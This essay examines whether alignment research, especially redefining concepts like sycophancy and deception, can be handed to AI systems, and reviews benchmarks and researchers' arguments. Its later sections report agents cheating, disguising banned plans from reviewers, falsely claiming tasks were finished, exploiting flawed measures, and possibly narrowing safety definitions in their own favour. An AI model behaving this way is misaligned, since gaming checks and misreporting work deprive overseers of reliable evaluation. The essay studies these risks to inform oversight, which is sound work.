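Other benchmarks test reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three of them into one score, where guessing gets 0.

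The largest part, LMCA, makes up 60% of the index. It contains 560 short texts that defend a position on topics such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, with 1,461 arguments against them. Models rate the arguments. The score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the results. Because experts don't agree perfectly, even an ideal model would probably score only about 85.

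Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should never give a higher probability to A and B both being true than to A alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself. Scores of about 100 are possible on these two parts, so the highest realistic total is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

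These skills would help a system revise a concept, since it would have to recognise a good objection and avoid contradicting itself. But the index does not test whether a model can produce a concept, and consistent beliefs can rest on a flawed one, as an eighteenth-century chemist's beliefs about phlogiston could have done. Emery Cooper also rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, so a model that had good reasons to draw a distinction differently from Cooper could lose marks for it. Cooper and colleagues can use LMCA to test how well models write new arguments, but this does not yet count towards the index.

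*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated figure for human researchers is 77%. Automated judges also perform weakly in other sciences. A system that generated many redefinitions of a concept therefore could not yet rely on a model to select the ones that experts would consider worth pursuing.

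### Where the results fall on the scale

| Work | What people fixed | What the AI systems did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The problem, models, data, PGR and starting directions | Invented and tested training methods | 1, nominally 2 |
| Ten alignment failures | The failures and their benchmarks | Improved mostly known methods | 1 |
| TasteVal | The problems and scores | Chose and interpreted experiments | 0 and 1 |
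| TasteVal with the score hidden | The problems and the hidden score | Built their own evaluation data | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index and TASTE | The arguments or proposals, and most of the correct answers | Judged them, or answered questions | 0 |

None of these results reaches level 3, whereas the researchers who studied reward-seeking took several level 3 steps in a single project. But this is only weak evidence that AI systems can't take such steps, because none of the tasks rewarded them for doing so.

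A direct test could start with a group of models that all cheat equally often on coding tasks, some from a narrow habit and others because they do whatever they predict the grader will reward. An AI system would experiment on these models and then predict which ones will break a promise when the grader changes. If it used only the category "reward hacking", it would make the same prediction for all of them. To do better, it would have to find the difference between the two kinds of model and a way to measure it. The newest AI systems may already have been trained on text about reward-seeking, so testers would need to build the models around a different, unpublished distinction.

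## Whether to hand conceptual alignment work to AI systems

No AI system is known to have redefined an alignment concept, but the companies that build these systems plan to have them do a growing share of alignment research. Researchers disagree about whether that share should include the conceptual work. Some would let AI systems propose definitions for people to check. Others would have people define the terms and AI systems run the experiments. A third group thinks people who can't do the conceptual work themselves won't be able to tell whether an AI system has done it well.

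### Delegating the work and checking it

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, made the case for delegation in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that people only have to build an AI system that makes progress on alignment faster than they do, and then check its work, rather than solve alignment once and for all. His main premise is that evaluation is easier than generation. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Leike admits there are exceptions. For example, it is easier to write your signature than to judge whether a given squiggle is yours.

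In 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to put this into practice. The plan, as described in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) says this system could also do alignment research. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, which are part of a framing. Anthropic says automating alignment research will help safety work keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

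In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike restated the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves. He reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success, despite much work on them in 2025. But he thinks automated research can make a lot of progress without solving how to train models on such tasks. Researchers could write a scoring guide for a vague goal, let the system optimise against it, and refine the guide until it is hard to exploit. This could become a form of epistemic iteration, but in Leike's description people refine the guide, so they would still do much of the conceptual work.

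### Keeping the concepts and delegating the tests

Labs currently leave most of the framing to people. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that very little of what its coding agents write is high-level planning. Even Leike wrote in 2022 that choosing what to work on was the part of research he would least like to entrust to models that might not be aligned.

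Chen, Wen and Kirchner make the clearest proposal for dividing the work this way in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the study in which Claude worked on ten alignment failures. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods on a scale people can't match, and people refine the best ones. Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the division well because people had already characterised the failures.

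One of their experiments suggests that people have little to add on methods. Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea and in 30 where they chose their own direction. The agents never had to choose the benchmarks, so the study supports delegating methods but doesn't show that people must still set the definitions.

### Learning to do the work before delegating it

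In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) argues that people cannot rely on delegating this research. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who outsource alignment research would be in the client's position.

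In one of his examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting which text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer. The colleague's finding is correct, but the boss considers only whether the answer is deceptive, and misses that it has nothing to do with whether people will be happy.

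Nobody in this example notices that anything has gone wrong, so they can't improve by trial and error. A better interface can prevent some mistakes. Wentworth recalls an aeroplane whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they landed, because the gear lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. A small rubber wheel on the gear lever fixed the problem. But the designer of an interface for alignment research would have to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to become better at it themselves, and he thinks even partial understanding would help.

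Wentworth later argued that the most likely route to disaster is "slop" rather than deliberate scheming by AI systems. Slop here means subtly bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work. Abram Demski finds the claim plausible in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025).

Joshua Clymer replies to such worries in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). He proposes grading agents on how they respond to evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties, so graders don't need to know the right answer. To keep graders from rewarding agreement with their own views, he would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. He accepts that the plan fails if the agents are already seriously misaligned.

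This kind of grading seems feasible, since Ríos-García and colleagues measured much the same behaviour in their study of how agents handle evidence. But an agent can respond well to evidence while using faulty terms, so Clymer's graders would also have to reward agents for questioning the terms.

### Whether people can recognise a bad concept

Leike's most relevant evidence that evaluation is easier comes from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because such committees reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't establish that a paper's concepts are sound, because reviewers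 in the same field share many concepts.

Leike is more doubtful about conceptual work. He wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress. However, he and a reviewer of Wentworth's essay both argue that if people could not evaluate alignment research, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. This is a good reason to think that people can eventually recognise a good idea, but not that they can do so quickly. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that physicists widely accepted the ether in the 19th century. Experiments and a rival theory eventually corrected them, but an undetected mistake in alignment could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

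AI systems also produce far more proposals than people do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. This can work when a reliable score picks out the good ideas, but the volume makes a fallible reviewer's job harder. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of good definitions and 5% of bad ones. If half of the submitted definitions are good, about 95% of the accepted ones are good. If only one in 100 is good, that share falls to about 15%.

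Training can make the reviewer less accurate too. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's plan, argues that optimising for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool them. Another replies that nobody knows how large this problem is for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

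When a concept has testable consequences, checking it is probably easier than inventing it. Højmark and colleagues, for instance, could check their measure of reward-seeking on models whose aims they already knew. Checking that a definition leaves nothing out is much harder, because a reviewer can test whether a proposed distinction matters, but no test shows that every important distinction has been included.

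The evidence on AI systems leaves the question mostly open. In the TASTE benchmark, experienced researchers agreed with each other about safety proposals more often than models agreed with them, so the researchers share some standard that the models have not fully learned. But the benchmark does not show whether that standard is right, or how often the researchers would accept a flawed definition written by a capable system.

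### A score that improves while the concept stays wrong

Experiments can reveal a bad concept, as they did with the boiling point of water. Scientists could see the problem because their thermometers did not depend on water always boiling at the same temperature. In automated alignment research, people often derive the tests from the definition of the concept, so a mistake in the definition carries over to all the tests.

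Sycophancy is a useful example. Chen and colleagues describe it as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Their benchmarks also cover other kinds of behaviour, such as biased feedback. But suppose a developer applied the description literally and set up a fleet of agents much like theirs:

1. The developer chooses three benchmarks in which users state false beliefs.
2. The agents train a model to stop agreeing. For each benchmark, the system calculates the share of the possible improvement that the model has achieved, (score − original score) / (1 − original score). If the shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.80. The mean falls to zero if any share is zero, so the agents can't neglect a benchmark.
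3. The model also improves on a hidden benchmark, where users state false beliefs about other subjects.
4. An auditing model invents new conversations to provoke the behaviour that the benchmarks measure, and the trained model does well.
5. Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following show no significant loss, and a monitor finds no cheating in the code.

Suppose a model passes every test for sycophancy. A user who is furious with her sister then asks for help with a cruel message, and the model tells her that sending it would be brave. None of the tests would count this as sycophancy, because she has stated no false belief.

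Suppose that in 10,000 conversations the original model agreed with a false belief in 100 and encouraged anger or a rash plan in another 300. The agents prevent 90 cases of the first kind and none of the second. By the developer's definition, which counts only the first kind, sycophancy has fallen by 90%. If the definition should cover both kinds, sycophancy has fallen from 400 cases to 310, or by 22.5%.

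More tests based on the same definition would increase the developer's confidence without fixing the problem. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this can happen when many studies share an assumption. Suppose a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. Treating the studies as independent multiplies the odds against scheming by 3¹⁰, which leaves about a 1 in 59,000 chance that the model is scheming. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a faulty definition of scheming, which would let a scheming model pass all ten as easily as an honest one. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 11, and further studies with the same definition would barely reduce it.

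In a similar case in April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), pre-release tests and a small user trial had generally looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their vague impression was a better warning than the test results. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, so the case shows a missing measure rather than a badly defined one.

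The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment also found flaws in their measure, but they used the flaws to raise their score. So experiments can expose a faulty measure, as long as the agent or a person has a reason to treat the fault as a discovery. Bowkis and colleagues think this will matter more once agents write their own measures, because any flaw in a measure would spread to all later research that optimises for it.

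In the sycophancy example, the developer could have someone who hasn't been given the definition read a random sample of conversations and note anything that seems harmful. A sample of 500 would contain about 15 in which the model encourages anger or a rash plan. The reader would still have to recognise that these belong in the same category as agreement with false beliefs, or that they need a concept of their own.

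### Whether a system would redefine terms in its own favour

A system that helps define "deception" also helps decide whether people will call it deceptive. Chen and colleagues define deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. A model that misleads people by leaving out facts would not count as deceptive. If such a model argued for keeping the definition narrow, its reasons might be good, but the narrow definition would also give it a better score.

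There is evidence that agents mislead reviewers to get better results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most cases the agent only reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of those eight reached the top three. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that current systems often oversell their work and play down problems, especially on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

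None of this evidence concerns definitions. No one seems to have caught a system changing a safety concept to protect itself, but few systems have had the opportunity. A system could do this without a secret plan. If developers reward it for low rates of deception, training could favour arguments for defining deception narrowly, just as it favours exaggerated reports of success.

Reviewers could apply the old and new definitions to the same conversations and read the ones that change category. They should be suspicious if a proposed definition of deception mostly reclassifies the system's own failures as acceptable behaviour. A model from another developer could help with this check, but a reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved* warns that closely related models may make the same mistakes, whereas independent groups of scientists can correct each other. Reviewers should also check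 definitions that people propose, since a company benefits too from a definition that makes its models look safe.

### Whether people could do the work in time

Agents already do a lot of work at the leading laboratories. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

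Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on alignment. If so, people could keep those decisions and still gain a lot from automation. Suppose they take 5% of the time. If AI systems make everything else ten times faster, research as a whole becomes

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/10) ≈ 6.9

times faster. But even if the rest took no time at all, research could become only 20 times faster. A laboratory that also delegated the decisions would have no such limit, so the pressure to delegate them will grow as AI improves. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

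Conceptual work may not need many people. A single research team took most of the recent steps in redefining reward-seeking. Much of the time it took to develop the concept of temperature went into building instruments and running experiments, which AI systems could now speed up. But nobody has measured how long it takes people to revise a concept when experiments are fast, so it is unknown whether people would finish in time.

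If they would not, definitions from AI systems might still not be good enough. Developers could also slow down. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Two weeks is short compared with the time conceptual work may need, but the pause shows that developers have some control over the schedule.

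### Results that would justify delegating

Level 2 work is less risky to delegate than level 3 work, because people can replace a new term with its definition and check what remains. Before relying on a system for level 2 work, testers could repeat the test with two kinds of cheating model on many groups of models, with each group built around a different unpublished distinction. The system should find and measure the distinction in most of the groups.

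The system should also not invent distinctions in control groups that have none. If it makes no false claims in 20 such groups, testers can be 95% confident only that its true rate of false claims is below 14%. They would need 59 groups without a false claim to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

Level 3 work needs stronger evidence, because redefining a term can change what earlier results mean. Four results together would make a reasonable case for delegating it:

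- **The system notices a bad term without a hint.** Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the records of research projects completed after their training data ends, and comparing how agents and people continue the work. Testers should include projects in which the researchers had to redefine a term, and stop the records just before they realised it.
- **It leaves sound terms alone.** Other projects should contain odd results that came from noise or a faulty instrument, where the researchers were right to keep their terms.
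- **Reviewers catch bad redefinitions.** Leike has described measuring how well people evaluate a model's answers by deliberately planting flaws in some of them. Testers could do this with definitions, and have another system try to hide the flaws. Some of the flawed definitions should make that system look safer than it is.
- **The new definition works better in practice.** Researchers should use the old and new definitions side by side on models that played no part in developing either. The new one should correctly predict failures that the old one misses, and researchers outside the company should get the same result.

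Reviewers would need to repeat the third test as systems improve, because people who can catch one model's errors may miss the next model's. A system that doesn't yet meet all four conditions could still suggest redefinitions, as long as people decide whether to adopt them and don't count a better score under a new definition as evidence for that definition.

No one can yet test the consequences of some conceptual work, such as deciding what it would mean for a system far more capable than people to be aligned. Leike suggests that an AI system could win over sceptics with papers on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, if specialists considered the papers real progress. This would be good evidence that the system can contribute ideas, but it would not justify letting the system settle such questions, because specialists might approve of a persuasive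 mistake. For this work, people could use AI systems to find objections and counterexamples while developing enough expertise to judge the answers themselves, as Wentworth recommends.
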